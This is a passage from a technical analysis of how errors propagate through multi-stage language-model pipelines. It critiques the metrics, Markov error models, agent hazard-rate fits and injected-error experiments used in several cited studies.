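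Subtracting only the reference noise floor can completely hide a real effect. Suppose the writer reports 10% or 20% with equal probability after a correct figure, and always 20% after a wrong one. The average distance between conditions is 5 percentage points and the reference noise floor is also 5, so the difference is zero even though the wrong figure clearly changes what the writer reports. The full formula gives 2 × 5 − 5 − 0 = 5.

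Dividing one energy distance by another also requires care, because with two possible outcomes the energy distance grows with the square of the change in probability. The experimenter moved the analyst's figure by 10 percentage points without any noise, so the energy distance between the original and altered figures is 20. Energy distances give the writer a gain of 7.2/20 = 0.36, whereas Wasserstein distances give 6/10 = 0.6. Taking the square root of both energy distances before dividing also gives 0.6.

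The runs must be independent, so they cannot be paired by random seed. With shared seeds, the two verbs in the earlier example would always match, and the formula would give 0 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −1. Even with independent runs, an estimate from a few samples can be slightly negative. Replacing such values with zero before averaging over tasks would bias the average upwards.

To ensure that $\mathcal{E}$ is never negative, the distance $d$ must satisfy a condition called negative type. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) states this condition as $\sum_{i,j} a_i a_j\, d(x_i, x_j) \le 0$ for any outputs $x_i$ and any weights $a_i$ that sum to zero. The changed-or-not indicator and the Jaccard distance satisfy it, but edit distance in general does not. A stronger version guarantees that $\mathcal{E}$ is zero only when the two distributions are equal.

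### Which noise to subtract

The right way to measure the noise floor is to hold the value at the corrupted stage fixed and re-run everything after it. Nilayam and Nayak instead re-run the whole pipeline on the same input, so their noise floor at later stages includes variation that earlier stages introduced.

The difference is large in their test on a public question-answering pipeline, which writes a search query, retrieves passages, writes another query, retrieves again and answers. Their noise floor for the first retrieval is 0.267, but the retrieved passages never differ when the query stays the same. The whole 0.267 comes from changes in the query, so subtracting it would remove the propagation that the experimenter wants to measure.

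Most of the variation at the second query comes from the stage itself. The average distance between second queries is 0.312 over all 1,500 pairs of runs, and 0.280 in pairs whose first query did not change. Nilayam and Nayak nonetheless report a gain of 3.23 from the first query to the second. They divide each pair's second distance by its first and average the ratios, without subtracting the stage's own variation. A pair with a distance of 0.02 at the first query and 0.28 at the second therefore contributes a ratio of 14, even if the second query would have varied that much with the first unchanged.

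The published averages allow a rough correction. Among the 1,344 pairs whose first query changed, the average distance works out at about 0.26 for the first query and 0.316 for the second, a ratio of 1.2. When the first query did not change, the second query's average distance was still 0.280. Subtracting that from 0.316 lowers the ratio to about 0.14. The 0.280 comes from only 156 pairs, perhaps from easier questions, but the corrected ratio makes 3.23 very hard to accept as the effect of the first query on the second.

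A high noise floor is not necessarily harmful in itself. In another of their pipelines, the stage that reranks search results had a noise floor of 0.538, compared with 0.178 for the stage that writes the answer. The team removed the reranker, and answer quality improved.

### What cosine distance misses

Cosine distance satisfies the negative-type condition but not the stronger one. Let $u$ and $v$ be the embeddings of $X$ and $Y$, scaled to length 1, with means $\mu_P$ and $\mu_Q$. Since $d(X, Y) = 1 - u \cdot v$ and the outputs are independent, the three averages are

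$$E\,d(X,Y) = 1 - \mu_P \cdot \mu_Q, \quad E\,d(X,X') = 1 - \lVert \mu_P \rVert^2, \quad E\,d(Y,Y') = 1 - \lVert \mu_Q \rVert^2.$$

Putting them into the formula leaves

$$\mathcal{E} = \lVert \mu_P \rVert^2 + \lVert \mu_Q \rVert^2 - 2\,\mu_P \cdot \mu_Q = \lVert \mu_P - \mu_Q \rVert^2.$$

So the corrected distance compares only the average embeddings. *Energy distance and kernel mean embeddings for two-sample survival testing* (2019) notes the same weakness for squared Euclidean distance, which is proportional to cosine distance for vectors of length 1.

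Two different sets of reports can have the same average embedding. Suppose reference reports have embeddings (0.6, 0.8, 0) or (0.6, −0.8, 0) with equal probability, and perturbed reports have (0.6, 0, 0.8) or (0.6, 0, −0.8) with equal probability. No reference report closely resembles a perturbed one, and the total variation distance between the two distributions is 1. Yet both averages are (0.6, 0, 0), so $\mathcal{E}$ is zero.

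The simplest fix is to use ordinary Euclidean distance between the embeddings, which is a constant times the square root of cosine distance. *High-dimensional Change-point Detection Using Generalized Homogeneity Metrics* (2021) lists it among the distances that satisfy the stronger condition. In the example, Euclidean distance gives 0.66 instead of zero.

The repair may help less in practice. *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023), a review, cites a result that in high dimensions the Euclidean version detects only differences in the means and in the total variance. For vectors of length 1, the total variance is $1 - \lVert \mu \rVert^2$, so the mean already determines it. If the result carries over to sentence embeddings, which have hundreds of dimensions, the Euclidean version will detect little more than the cosine version does. Neither version can detect a difference that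 the embedding model has removed, such as a changed digit.

### Uncertainty inherited from earlier steps

A different approach asks how strongly a step's output depends on earlier outputs. Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, use entropy $H$, a measure of how unpredictable an output is (one bit for a fair coin toss), and mutual information $I$, the amount by which knowing one output reduces the entropy of another. For a task $x$ and step outputs $y_1, \dots, y_t$, they split the uncertainty of step $t$ into its own part and an inherited part:

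$$H(y_t \mid x) = \underbrace{H(y_t \mid y_{1:t-1}, x)}_{\text{own}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{t-1} I(y_t; y_i \mid y_{i+1:t-1}, x)}_{\text{inherited}}.$$

Mutual information measures inherited uncertainty, which is different from inherited error. Suppose the analyst always computes growth correctly from the extractor's note. If the extractor writes 110 or 120 with equal probability, the analyst inherits one bit. If the extractor writes 120 in only 5% of runs and 110 in the rest, the analyst inherits 0.29 bits. If the extractor writes 120 every time, the analyst inherits zero bits, although every report is wrong. The analyst's kernel is the same in all three cases, so mutual information also depends on how much the earlier stage's output varies.

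For a particular earlier output, Duan and colleagues replace mutual information with a Kullback-Leibler divergence. It compares the next step's distribution after that output with its distribution averaged over all possible earlier outputs, which serves as the reference for the pipeline's usual behaviour. Estimating this average takes a lot of computation because the next step has to run from many different earlier outputs.

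They approximate it by assuming that similar earlier outputs lead to similar next steps. The approximate average is the known distribution multiplied by a sum of similarity weights, and when they divide one by the other, the distribution cancels:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{PMI}} = -\log \sum_{n} K\big(d(y_{t-1}^{(n)}, y_{t-1}^{(k)})\big).$$

The function $K$ gives more weight to samples $y_{t-1}^{(n)}$ that lie close to $y_{t-1}^{(k)}$, the output the run used. Nothing about step $t$ remains in the formula, so a step that copies its input and a step that ignores it get the same inherited uncertainty. The estimate therefore measures the spread of earlier outputs and cannot show whether that spread propagates.

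The uncertainty estimate still helps predict which runs will fail. Duan and colleagues score this by the probability that a failed run receives higher uncertainty than a successful one, where 0.5 is chance. On operating-system tasks, the average score over five models was 0.771, against 0.748 for the best alternative. On a set of multi-step questions, it was 0.628 against 0.593. Removing the inherited part of the uncertainty lowered the score on the operating-system tasks by 0.044 to 0.067, depending on the model.

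Duan and colleagues also find that the inherited part dominates after the first few steps. This is weak evidence of amplification, because the inherited part is a sum that gains a term at every step. They normalise their totals to offset this bias towards longer runs.

### Scores of wrongness

Distances between outputs or distributions can't show whether a change made the result worse. Suppose the true revenue is 110, but the extractor misreads it as 120 in the reference run, so setting the note to 110 corrects the mistake. In the table, the distance is the difference divided by the larger value, and the error is relative to true growth of 10%.

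| Note, reference → perturbed | Growth, reference → perturbed | Distance | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 → 120 | 10% → 20% | 0.5 | +1 |
| 120 → 110 | 20% → 10% | 0.5 | −1 |
| 120 → 100 | 20% → 0% | 1 | 0 |

The distance is largest in the case where the error did not change, since 0% and 20% are equally wrong. Experimenters should therefore record the distance between the two runs and the error of each. If a study contained equal numbers of the first two cases, the average change in error would be zero and the average distance would be 0.5. Reporting only the change in error would suggest that the note has no influence, and reporting only the distance would hide that half of the changes were improvements.

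For free text, Yu and colleagues score severity with a language model, which grades each output from 0 to 4 for factual errors, hallucination, unfaithfulness to sources and irrelevance. The signed change in severity is the difference between the two grades. Subtracting grades assumes that they are equally spaced, so that going from 0 to 1 counts as much as going from 3 to 4.

They checked these signed changes on 200 pairs of outputs, using GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 as reference graders. Their agreement statistic reaches 1 only if two graders give identical scores. The two reference models scored 0.93 for factual errors and 0.75 for hallucination. The cheaper models considered for the main experiments reached at most about 0.87 for factual errors and 0.60 for hallucination against the combined reference. Judgments of faithfulness to sources varied more depending on the model and the prompt's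 wording. These results measure only agreement among models, which could share the same mistakes.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the check covers severity but does not validate the distances. For their prediction experiments, a model scored the distances directly. Its input named the injected error and included an instruction not to treat that information as evidence. Naming the error may make a difference easier to find, so those distances could be too large. Anyone repeating the measurement can avoid this problem by withholding that information and including some pairs without an injected error.

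Dividing one stage's error score by another's also requires the scores to mean the same thing at both stages, which was the difficulty with CHARM's scores. A grade of 2 for a wrong revenue figure may not be comparable to a grade of 2 for a misleading paragraph. Recording only whether each output is right or wrong avoids this problem, but treats all wrong outputs alike.

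## Modelling each stage as right or wrong

If every output counts simply as right or wrong, two probabilities describe a stage. The fresh-error probability $a$ is the chance of a wrong output when the input was right. The survival probability $s$ is the chance of a wrong output when the input was already wrong. The error rate after stage $k$, written $e_k$, then follows

$$e_k = a\,(1 - e_{k-1}) + s\,e_{k-1}.$$

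If the analyst receives a note with the wrong revenue, corrects it from the filing and then makes a mistake in the division, the output is still wrong and counts towards $s$. The analyst would have been wrong with probability $a$ anyway, so the effect of the wrong note is $s - a$.

### From one stage to many

Assume that $a$ and $s$ are the same at every stage. One error rate, $e^*$, then stays the same from stage to stage. It solves $e^* = a(1 - e^*) + s e^*$, so

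$$e^* = \frac{a}{1 - s + a}.$$

Subtracting this equation from the recursion gives $e_k - e^* = (s - a)(e_{k-1} - e^*)$. Each stage multiplies the distance from $e^*$ by $s - a$. A pipeline that starts from a right input has $e_0 = 0$, and after $n$ stages

$$e_n = \frac{a}{1 - s + a}\,\big[1 - (s - a)^n\big].$$

A pipeline that starts from a wrong input has $e_0 = 1$. After $n$ stages, its error rate minus that of a pipeline that starts from a correct input is $(s - a)^n$, which is the effect of the one initial error. The values for $a = 0.05$ are as follows.

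| Stages | Error rate, $s = 0.9$ | Error rate, $s = 1$ | Effect of one initial error, $s = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.850 |
| 3 | 0.129 | 0.143 | 0.614 |
| 5 | 0.185 | 0.226 | 0.444 |
| 10 | 0.268 | 0.401 | 0.197 |
| 20 | 0.320 | 0.642 | 0.039 |
| 50 | 0.333 | 0.923 | 0.0003 |

With $s = 0.9$, a third of outputs are wrong in the long run, but by then an error in the original input has almost no effect. Each stage repairs an inherited error with probability 0.1, so a run of wrong outputs lasts ten stages on average, and later stages keep introducing new errors.

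The factor $s - a$ lies between −1 and 1, and its absolute value is the contraction coefficient of a two-state kernel. The two-state model can therefore describe persistence and recovery but not amplification, since an output that is already wrong cannot become more wrong in this model.

The limit is very sensitive to $s$ when $s$ is close to 1. If 90 of 100 inserted errors survive, the 95% confidence interval for $s$ is about 0.84 to 0.96. With $a = 0.05$, the limit could then be anywhere from 0.24 to 0.56.

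### Pipelines that never recover

Setting $s = 1$ gives a limit of 1 and turns the closed form into

$$e_n = 1 - (1 - a)^n,$$

the formula already met as the chance of at least one fresh error. After 10 stages it gives 0.401, where a survival probability of 0.9 gives 0.268.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* derives this formula for a chain of agents under attack. The proposition assumes that the agents err independently with the same probability, and that the chain's result is wrong if and only if at least one agent's result is wrong.

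These assumptions conflict if read literally. The chain's result is the last agent's result, so if an error by the first agent always makes the chain wrong, it also makes the last agent wrong, and the two agents' errors are not independent. The assumptions are consistent only if an agent's "error" means a fresh error, in which case the third assumption means that $s = 1$.

If later agents can repair errors, the proposition gives the formula only as an upper bound on the error rate. The true error rate also falls below the formula's value when errors tend to occur together, for instance because the models share biases. The bound holds whenever each step errs with probability at most $a$ given that all earlier steps were right. This condition is weaker than independence, as *The Deterministic Horizon* points out for reasoning steps.

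*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) derives the matching success probability, $(1 - a)^n$, for steps within one model's reasoning. The formula assumes that steps fail independently and that the answer is right only if every step is right. The paper's arithmetic experiments measure complete answers, so they don't test whether the steps fail independently.

### Constant hazard in AI agents

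The same formula underlies a well-known analysis of how often AI agents succeed. The research organisation METR tests agents on tasks and records how long each task takes a human. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that METR's results fit a constant hazard reasonably well. A hazard is the chance of failing in the next moment after succeeding so far, with time measured here in minutes of human work.

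In terms of stages, this is a constant $a$ with $s = 1$. For $a = 0.05$, the success rate halves every 13.5 stages. The model also predicts that the longest task an agent completes 80% of the time is 0.32 times as long as the longest it completes 50% of the time. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes.

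In February 2026, Ord withdrew the hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. New fits to METR's data used the Weibull distribution, whose shape parameter is below 1 if the hazard falls over time. The estimated parameter was below 1 for every model, and mostly around 0.6.

But recovery also flattens the success curve, so flattening alone does not show that the hazard falls within a task. With $s = 0.9$, success levels off at two-thirds and never falls to one half. Mixing easy and hard tasks has a similar effect, as Ord noted in a 2025 footnote.

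Suppose half of all tasks have $a = 0.02$, the other half have $a = 0.20$, and no stage ever recovers. The first stage fails in 11% of runs. Among runs still right after ten stages, the next stage fails in only 4%, because most of the tasks with $a = 0.20$ have already failed. The hazard falls in the pooled data although it is constant within every task.

Repeated runs can distinguish the two explanations. In this mixture, two runs of the same ten-stage task both succeed with probability 0.34, and so does a single run of a twenty-stage task. These probabilities are equal for any mixture of constant hazards, provided the mixture is the same at both lengths. If the hazard fell within tasks, a twenty-stage run would be more likely to succeed than two ten-stage runs would be to both succeed, and if it rose, less likely.

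Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, applied a test of this kind to two releases of METR's data and found no evidence of a falling hazard for any model. In the older release, the results for all five frontier models point towards a rising hazard. The results for the newer release depend on how METR obtained the human completion times. They point towards a rising hazard for nine of ten frontier models when all tasks are included, but for none when the sample is limited to tasks that humans completed while being timed.

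The test assumes that runs of a task are independent, that difficulty has the same distribution at every task length, and that a short task can be treated as the beginning of a longer one. A rising hazard may therefore mean that errors compound or that long tasks are disproportionately hard for agents.

### The Hallucination Snowball

Inserting known errors into a pipeline gives more direct evidence about whether they survive. Singh and Pawar did this in *The Hallucination Snowball*, presented at an ICML workshop in 2026. Their four agents answered 140 questions about company filings. For each question, a program altered two or three of the Researcher agent's figures (346 in all), changing dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15 to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points.

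Two detectors then checked each agent's output for the altered figures. One was GPT-4o, acting as a judge without access to the correct figures, and the other was a program that compared numbers with reference values.

| Output examined | GPT-4o judge | Numeric matcher | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
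| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Singh and Pawar conclude that the pipeline makes errors harder to detect and that 23.7% survive undetected in the final report. But a figure that had dropped out of the report would presumably also count as undetected. The matcher's detection rate fell by 25 points here, while in a later experiment without checks, the share of altered figures still in the text fell by 36 points between the first agent and the last. Part of the decline in detection may therefore be due to errors disappearing from the text rather than becoming harder to detect.

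They found that each altered figure was caught by at least one of the two detectors at one or more of the four stages. They also write that every altered figure was detectable at the first stage, but their table gives 97.7% for that stage.

The later experiment used Gemini 2.5 Flash for all four agents and compared three pipelines. The first had no checks, the second had a numeric check after the Reviewer, and the third had a check, or gate, at each of the three handoffs and passed corrections on to the next agent.

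| | No checks | Check at the end | Gates at handoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered figures in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of altered figures | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Internal consistency (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The gates clearly worked, but they reduced consistency somewhat. Singh and Pawar attribute most of that loss to gaps in the text where an agent removed a wrong figure without inserting the right one. The final check could detect errors but not correct them, so it could hardly have reduced their number, which makes the comparison with it less informative than it looks. The 2.3-point difference from the pipeline without checks is probably ordinary variation between runs.

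### Whether the gates miss independently

The three gates missed 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3% of the altered figures. Singh and Pawar treat these rates as the probabilities of escaping across each handoff and multiply them:

$$0.246 \times 0.483 \times 0.893 = 0.106.$$

They measured 16.2% and attribute the gap to figures that changed format, such as "$71.2 billion" becoming "71.2B", which the gates then failed to match. But the measured miss rates already include such failures. Reformatting can explain the gap only if several gates tend to miss the same figures, in which case the overall rates should not have been multiplied.

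The product is correct if the second rate applies to figures that the first gate missed, and the third to figures that the first two missed. Singh and Pawar describe the rates that way, but their published counts have the same denominator for both gates. The second gate's detection rate of 51.7% is 179 of 346 figures, and the third gate's 10.7% is 37 of 346. The widths of the confidence intervals also fit a sample of 346 for each gate.

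The first gate caught 261 figures and missed 85. All three together caught 266, or 76.9%, so the second and third gates caught only 5 of the 85 the first had missed. If the gates had been independent, the second and third would have caught about 48 of the 85, for a total of 89.4%.

This is unsurprising because the three gates run the same matching program with the same tolerance. A figure that the program cannot match at the first handoff will often go unmatched at the next. The first gate had already flagged at least 174 of the 179 figures that the second gate caught, and those figures were still in the Analyst's text.

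The miss rates also rise for a reason unrelated to how well errors hide. A gate can't catch a figure that has already gone. Dividing each gate's catches by the number of altered figures still in the text it examined gives a much flatter decline. (The counts come from the published percentages.)

| Text examined | Altered figures present | Caught | Share of all 346 | Share of those present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
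| Researcher's | 335 | 261 | 75.4% | 78% |
| Analyst's | 243 | 179 | 51.7% | 74% |
| Writer's | 85 | 37 | 10.7% | 44% |

The third gate caught 44% of the altered figures that reached it, which still makes it the weakest gate. Singh and Pawar interpret its miss rate of 89.3% as a sign that errors become almost irrecoverable once the Writer has turned them into prose, but most of the fall in the catch rate from 51.7% to 10.7% reflects the fact that fewer errors reached the third gate.

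### Miss rates and survival probabilities

A gate's miss rate is the chance that its checker overlooks an error at a handoff. The survival probability is the chance that the next agent's output is wrong when its input was wrong. An unchecked pipeline has no gates, so the miss rate can't predict what happens in one.

Without checks, 96.8% of the altered figures were present after the first stage, 92.2% after the second, 65.9% after the third and 60.7% after the fourth. Dividing each share by the one before gives a rough estimate of the probability that an altered figure survives each later agent.

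| Handoff | Gate's miss rate | Survival without checks |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher to Analyst | 24.6% | 95% |
| Analyst to Writer | 48.3% | 71% |
| Writer to Reviewer | 89.3% | 92% |

The Analyst kept almost every altered figure, although the gate before it missed the fewest. These ratios are approximate because they don't account for figures that disappear and later return, or for errors that survive only in a derived figure.

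Even in the pipeline with gates, a figure that escapes every gate may not reach the final report. Eighty figures, or 23.1%, escaped all three gates, but only 56 were in the final reports, so at least 24 must have dropped out without a gate catching them. The prediction of 10.6% is fairly close to the measured 16.2% partly because two mistakes offset each other. Treating the gates as independent makes the prediction too low, and ignoring the figures that drop out without being caught makes it too high.

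### Testing the Markov assumption

The recursion relies on the Markov assumption that once one knows whether the latest output is wrong, earlier history makes no difference to what comes next. This has a consequence that anyone can check. If a stage's output is wrong, the probability that the output two stages later is wrong should be

$$s^2 + (1 - s)\,a,$$

because the error either survives both stages or disappears at the first and gives way to a fresh one at the second. With $s = 0.9$ and $a = 0.05$, that is 0.815.

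Suppose the example with easy and hard questions has more stages, all of which ignore what earlier ones wrote. The estimates from the logs are $a \approx 0.24$ and $s \approx 0.43$. The Markov model then predicts that 33% of errors will be followed by another error two stages later. The true figure is 43%, the same as one stage later, because each question is equally hard at every stage.

The model's limit in this example is $0.243/(1 - 0.433 + 0.243) = 0.30$, which equals the true error rate. This agreement is poor evidence for the model, because the formula gives the correct limit whenever as many outputs turn from right to wrong as from wrong to right, and that is always the case once the error rate has levelled off.

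*MarkovScale* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the two-state model to a language model that repeatedly revises its own answer to the same question, and the two-state model appears to predict well. On five mathematics benchmarks, the predicted final accuracy differed from the observed accuracy by 2.88 percentage points on average, and by at most 0.1 points on three of them. But if the transition rates come from the same runs as the observed accuracy, or from very similar ones, the match would be close even if history mattered a great deal. Repeated revision is also simpler than a pipeline, because every step has the same task.

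Singh and Pawar's data allow a test that uses more of the history. For 344 of the 346 figures, they list the stages at which at least one of the two detectors flagged the error. Of the 250 figures flagged in both the Analyst's and the Writer's text, both detectors missed only 2 at the final stage. Of the 13 flagged in the Writer's text but not in the Analyst's, both detectors missed 11 at the final stage.

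Under the Markov assumption, those two shares, 0.8% and 85%, should be about equal. The second group is small, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance, so "detected" and "undetected" can't be the two states of a Markov chain. A likely explanation is that some errors are hard to see throughout and a detector occasionally picks one up by luck. The test covers only detection, so the actual errors could still follow a Markov chain.

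*The Deterministic Horizon* reports that, within a single model's reasoning, a step contains an error in tracking the problem's state 3.1% of the time after a correct step and 8.9% of the time after a faulty one. If these rates were $a$ and $s$, over 90% of errors would vanish at the next step. More probably, the 8.9% is the rate of new mistakes after an earlier one and excludes the wrong state carried over from it. Error rates in these traces also rise with depth, so errors would cluster in the later steps even if none caused another.

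### What additional states would repair

One remedy is to split "wrong" into errors that a check can detect and errors that it cannot. With $a = 0.05$ and $s = 0.9$ as before, suppose each stage is followed by a gate that misses half of the fresh errors, and the pipeline repairs everything the gate catches. If the misses are independent, the gate halves both probabilities, to 0.025 and 0.45, and the long-run error rate falls from 0.333 to 0.043.

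Now suppose that half of the fresh errors stay invisible to every gate for as long as they survive, and that the gates catch all the others. Invisible errors arise with probability 0.025 and survive with probability 0.9, so the long-run error rate is $0.025/0.125 = 0.20$. A team that measured the gate's miss rate on fresh errors and assumed independence would underestimate the error rate by a factor of almost five. Singh and Pawar's later gates caught few additional errors, which suggests that their pipeline was much closer to this second case.

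An agent may not react to an error even when a checker could see it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. These figures can't be used to estimate $s$, because a sample of failures excludes runs in which an agent noticed the evidence and went on to succeed.

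How often errors are detected also depends on their type. Singh and Pawar asked four other models to find the altered figures in the Researcher's output. Each found 71 to 98% of the altered percentages but only 49 to 86% of the altered dollar amounts, which often remained plausible. The average detection rate over the two types will therefore change with the mix of errors, even if the pipeline stays the same.

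An error can also change type between stages. If the Writer drops the wrong revenue but keeps the growth rate calculated from it, a state for "wrong only in a derived figure" would record that the error has survived. Singh and Pawar name four states (raw fact, derived, narrative and invisible), but they assign them by stage, so every error in the Analyst's output counts as derived. Their model therefore cannot distinguish a copied figure from a converted one.

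A graded score can record finer differences than a few types can. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) gives each agent's output a hallucination score and models the scores as a linear process, with a coefficient for how strongly earlier errors persist. The recursion for $e_k$ has the same linear form, with $s - a$ as its coefficient. A coefficient on scores can describe amplification because it can exceed 1, but its value depends on the scale of the score.

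Difficulty needs different treatment because it usually belongs to the task and stays the same from stage to stage. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) measures how likely each item in a long answer is to be right, given the share of earlier items that were right. Models were vulnerable to their earlier mistakes on most tasks, but less vulnerable on code and even more vulnerable on Kronecker products (a matrix operation). A single pair of probabilities for all these tasks would describe none of them well. Hard questions could also produce part of this pattern without any propagation.

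The simplest fix is to estimate $a$ and $s$ separately for each difficulty level, run the recursion for each level, and average the resulting error rates. Averaging $a$ and $s$ before running the recursion would repeat the mistake in the example with easy and hard questions. If tasks have no difficulty labels, repeated runs of the same task can indicate how hard it is.

A model with more states needs more data, because $m$ states have $m(m-1)$ free transition probabilities at each stage. That is 2 for a model with only right and wrong, 12 for four states and 30 for six. With six states, 346 injected errors would provide about a dozen observations per probability. Using a separate two-state model for each of three fixed difficulty levels requires only 6 probabilities per stage.

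## Measuring the gain of one stage

In the two-state model, a stage's gain is $s - a$, the factor by which it multiplies the effect of an earlier error. Stages that produce figures and paragraphs need a more general definition, which can describe either the worst input or the average one.

### The worst case

Suppose two distributions $P$ and $Q$ describe what a stage might receive, and its kernel $K$ turns them into the output distributions $PK$ and $QK$. The contraction coefficient is the largest possible ratio of the total variation distance after the stage to the distance before it:

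$$\eta(K) = \sup_{P \neq Q} \frac{D_{TV}(PK, QK)}{D_{TV}(P, Q)}.$$

This ratio never exceeds 1. To see why, take any event $E$ at the output, such as "the report gives growth of 20%", and write $K(E \mid u)$ for its probability when the input is $u$. Then

$$PK(E) - QK(E) = \sum_u \big[P(u) - Q(u)\big]\, K(E \mid u).$$

Let $t = D_{TV}(P, Q)$. The positive differences $P(u) - Q(u)$ add up to $t$ and the negative ones to $-t$, so the sum is at most

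$$t\,\Big(\max_u K(E \mid u) - \min_u K(E \mid u)\Big) \le t.$$

This holds for every event, so $D_{TV}(PK, QK) \le D_{TV}(P, Q)$. Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality.

The expression in brackets is at most the total variation distance between the outputs for some two inputs. Two fixed inputs are also a distance of 1 apart, so the coefficient is simply the largest distance between the outputs for any two inputs:

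$$\eta(K) = \max_{u, u'} D_{TV}\big(K(\cdot \mid u), K(\cdot \mid u')\big).$$

Polyanskiy and Wu (2015), in *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks*, credit this formula to Roland Dobrushin. The two-state model has only two inputs, right and wrong, which lead to a wrong output with probabilities $a$ and $s$ respectively. The coefficient is therefore $|s - a|$, or 0.85 for $s = 0.9$ and $a = 0.05$.

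A single corruption replaces one fixed text with another, so the total variation distance between the two starts at 1 whatever the corruption's size, and later stages can only keep that distance or reduce it. Other f-divergences don't help because, as Polyanskiy and Wu explain, their contraction coefficients are never larger than that of total variation and are often smaller. For a stage that flips a yes/no value with probability 0.1, the coefficient is 0.8 for total variation and 0.64 for the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Showing that a stage amplified a corruption therefore requires a distance that depends on the corruption's size.

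The inequality is still useful for checking measurements. Suppose an experimenter records only whether revenue rose or fell from last year's 100. Notes that give revenue as 110 and 120 then look identical, but the analyst reports 10% growth for one and 20% for the other. The total variation distance appears to rise from 0 to 1 because the first measurement did not record the difference between the notes. An increase too large to be sampling error always means that the earlier measurement left out part of the state.

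The coefficient is less useful for describing a language-model stage, because it measures the worst case. An analyst who corrects 99 kinds of wrong note but copies the hundredth unchanged can have a coefficient of 1. For some kernels, the worst case is also the typical one. *On the Contractivity of Privacy Mechanisms* (Diaz, Sankar and Kairouz, 2018) analyses a mechanism that in effect keeps a person's answer with a fixed probability and otherwise draws one at random. This mechanism brings every pair of input distributions closer by the same factor. Nothing suggests that a language model treats all wrong inputs so evenly. Testing a few inputs also gives only a lower bound on the coefficient.

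### Gains above one

The Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance between outputs paired as closely as possible, takes size into account. With a distance $d_i$ on the input and $d_j$ on the output, the worst-case gain is

$$L(K) = \sup_{x \neq x'} \frac{W_{d_j}\big(K(\cdot \mid x), K(\cdot \mid x')\big)}{d_i(x, x')}.$$

Mathematicians call $L$ a Lipschitz constant. If both distances are 1 for any change and 0 for no change, the Wasserstein distance equals the total variation distance and $L$ equals $\eta$. If the distances instead depend on the size of the change, $L$ can exceed 1.

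If distance is the difference between two values divided by the larger one, the analyst who always calculates correctly has a gain of 6 when the revenue in the note changes from 110 to 120. The gain is much larger near zero growth. Changing revenue from 100.5 to 101 is a distance of only about 0.005, but it doubles growth from 0.5% to 1%, so the gain is 101. No finite bound on the gain holds for every company, so anyone who states a worst-case gain has to state the range of inputs it covers.

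The other inputs also have to stay the same. *FlowForge* (2026), a paper on a staged model for predicting fluid flow, makes this explicit by bounding how much a stage's output changes when its context changes but the flow field stays fixed. For the analyst, last year's revenue must be the same in both notes.

A Lipschitz constant $L$ that holds for pairs of fixed inputs also holds for two distributions of inputs. If we pair the inputs as closely as possible, then pair the outputs within each pair of inputs, the average output distance is at most $L$ times the average input distance. *WaSP* (2026) uses a similar pairing argument for neural networks that learn to solve equations, and its factor, a product of two Lipschitz constants, may exceed 1. By contrast, *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness* (2025) cites earlier work to assume a constant below 1 for each step of a model's reasoning,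 and concludes that extra steps dampen a disturbance in the input. That conclusion depends on the assumption, which even a pipeline stage that makes no mistakes can violate, as the analyst does.

The gain also has a ceiling. The Wasserstein distance is at most the total variation distance times the largest possible distance between two outputs. (*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a bound of this kind in one of its proofs.) If the output distance cannot exceed 1, a corruption of size $d$ therefore has a gain of at most $1/d$. Nilayam and Nayak's changes to the rewritten query had average sizes of 0.70 to 0.75. Under that limit, a change of 0.7 has a gain of at most about 1.4. A change of 0.01 could have a gain of 100, so published gains are hard to compare unless they come with the size of the corruption.

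### Average gains in three pipelines

Most teams care about typical behaviour, which an average describes better. Nilayam and Nayak define the edge sensitivity of a connection from stage $i$ to stage $j$ as

$$\sigma_{ij} = E\!\left[\frac{d_j}{d_i} \;\middle|\; d_i > \epsilon\right],$$

where $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the distances between two runs at the two stages. The inputs to stage $j$ should differ only in the part that comes from stage $i$. The threshold $\epsilon$, which they set to 0.01, prevents division by zero. They call a connection an amplifier if $\sigma_{ij}$ is above 1 and an absorber if it is below 1.

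They used logs to estimate the following values for their first commercial pipeline. Occurrence-lift is how much more often the later output differs when the earlier one does.

| Connection | Pairs above threshold | Mean ratio | Median ratio | Occurrence-lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query rewriter to document retrieval | 266 | 1.128 | 0.650 | 0.994 |
| Query rewriter to planner | 421 | 0.297 | 0.141 | 0.27 |
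| Message classifier to planner | 109 | 0.857 | 0.327 | 0.041 |
| Document retrieval to planner | 267 | 0.295 | 0.230 | 0.27 |
| Document retrieval to reply writer | 267 | 0.313 | 0.088 | 0.04 |
| Planner to reply writer | 943 | 1.069 | 0.537 | 0.14 |

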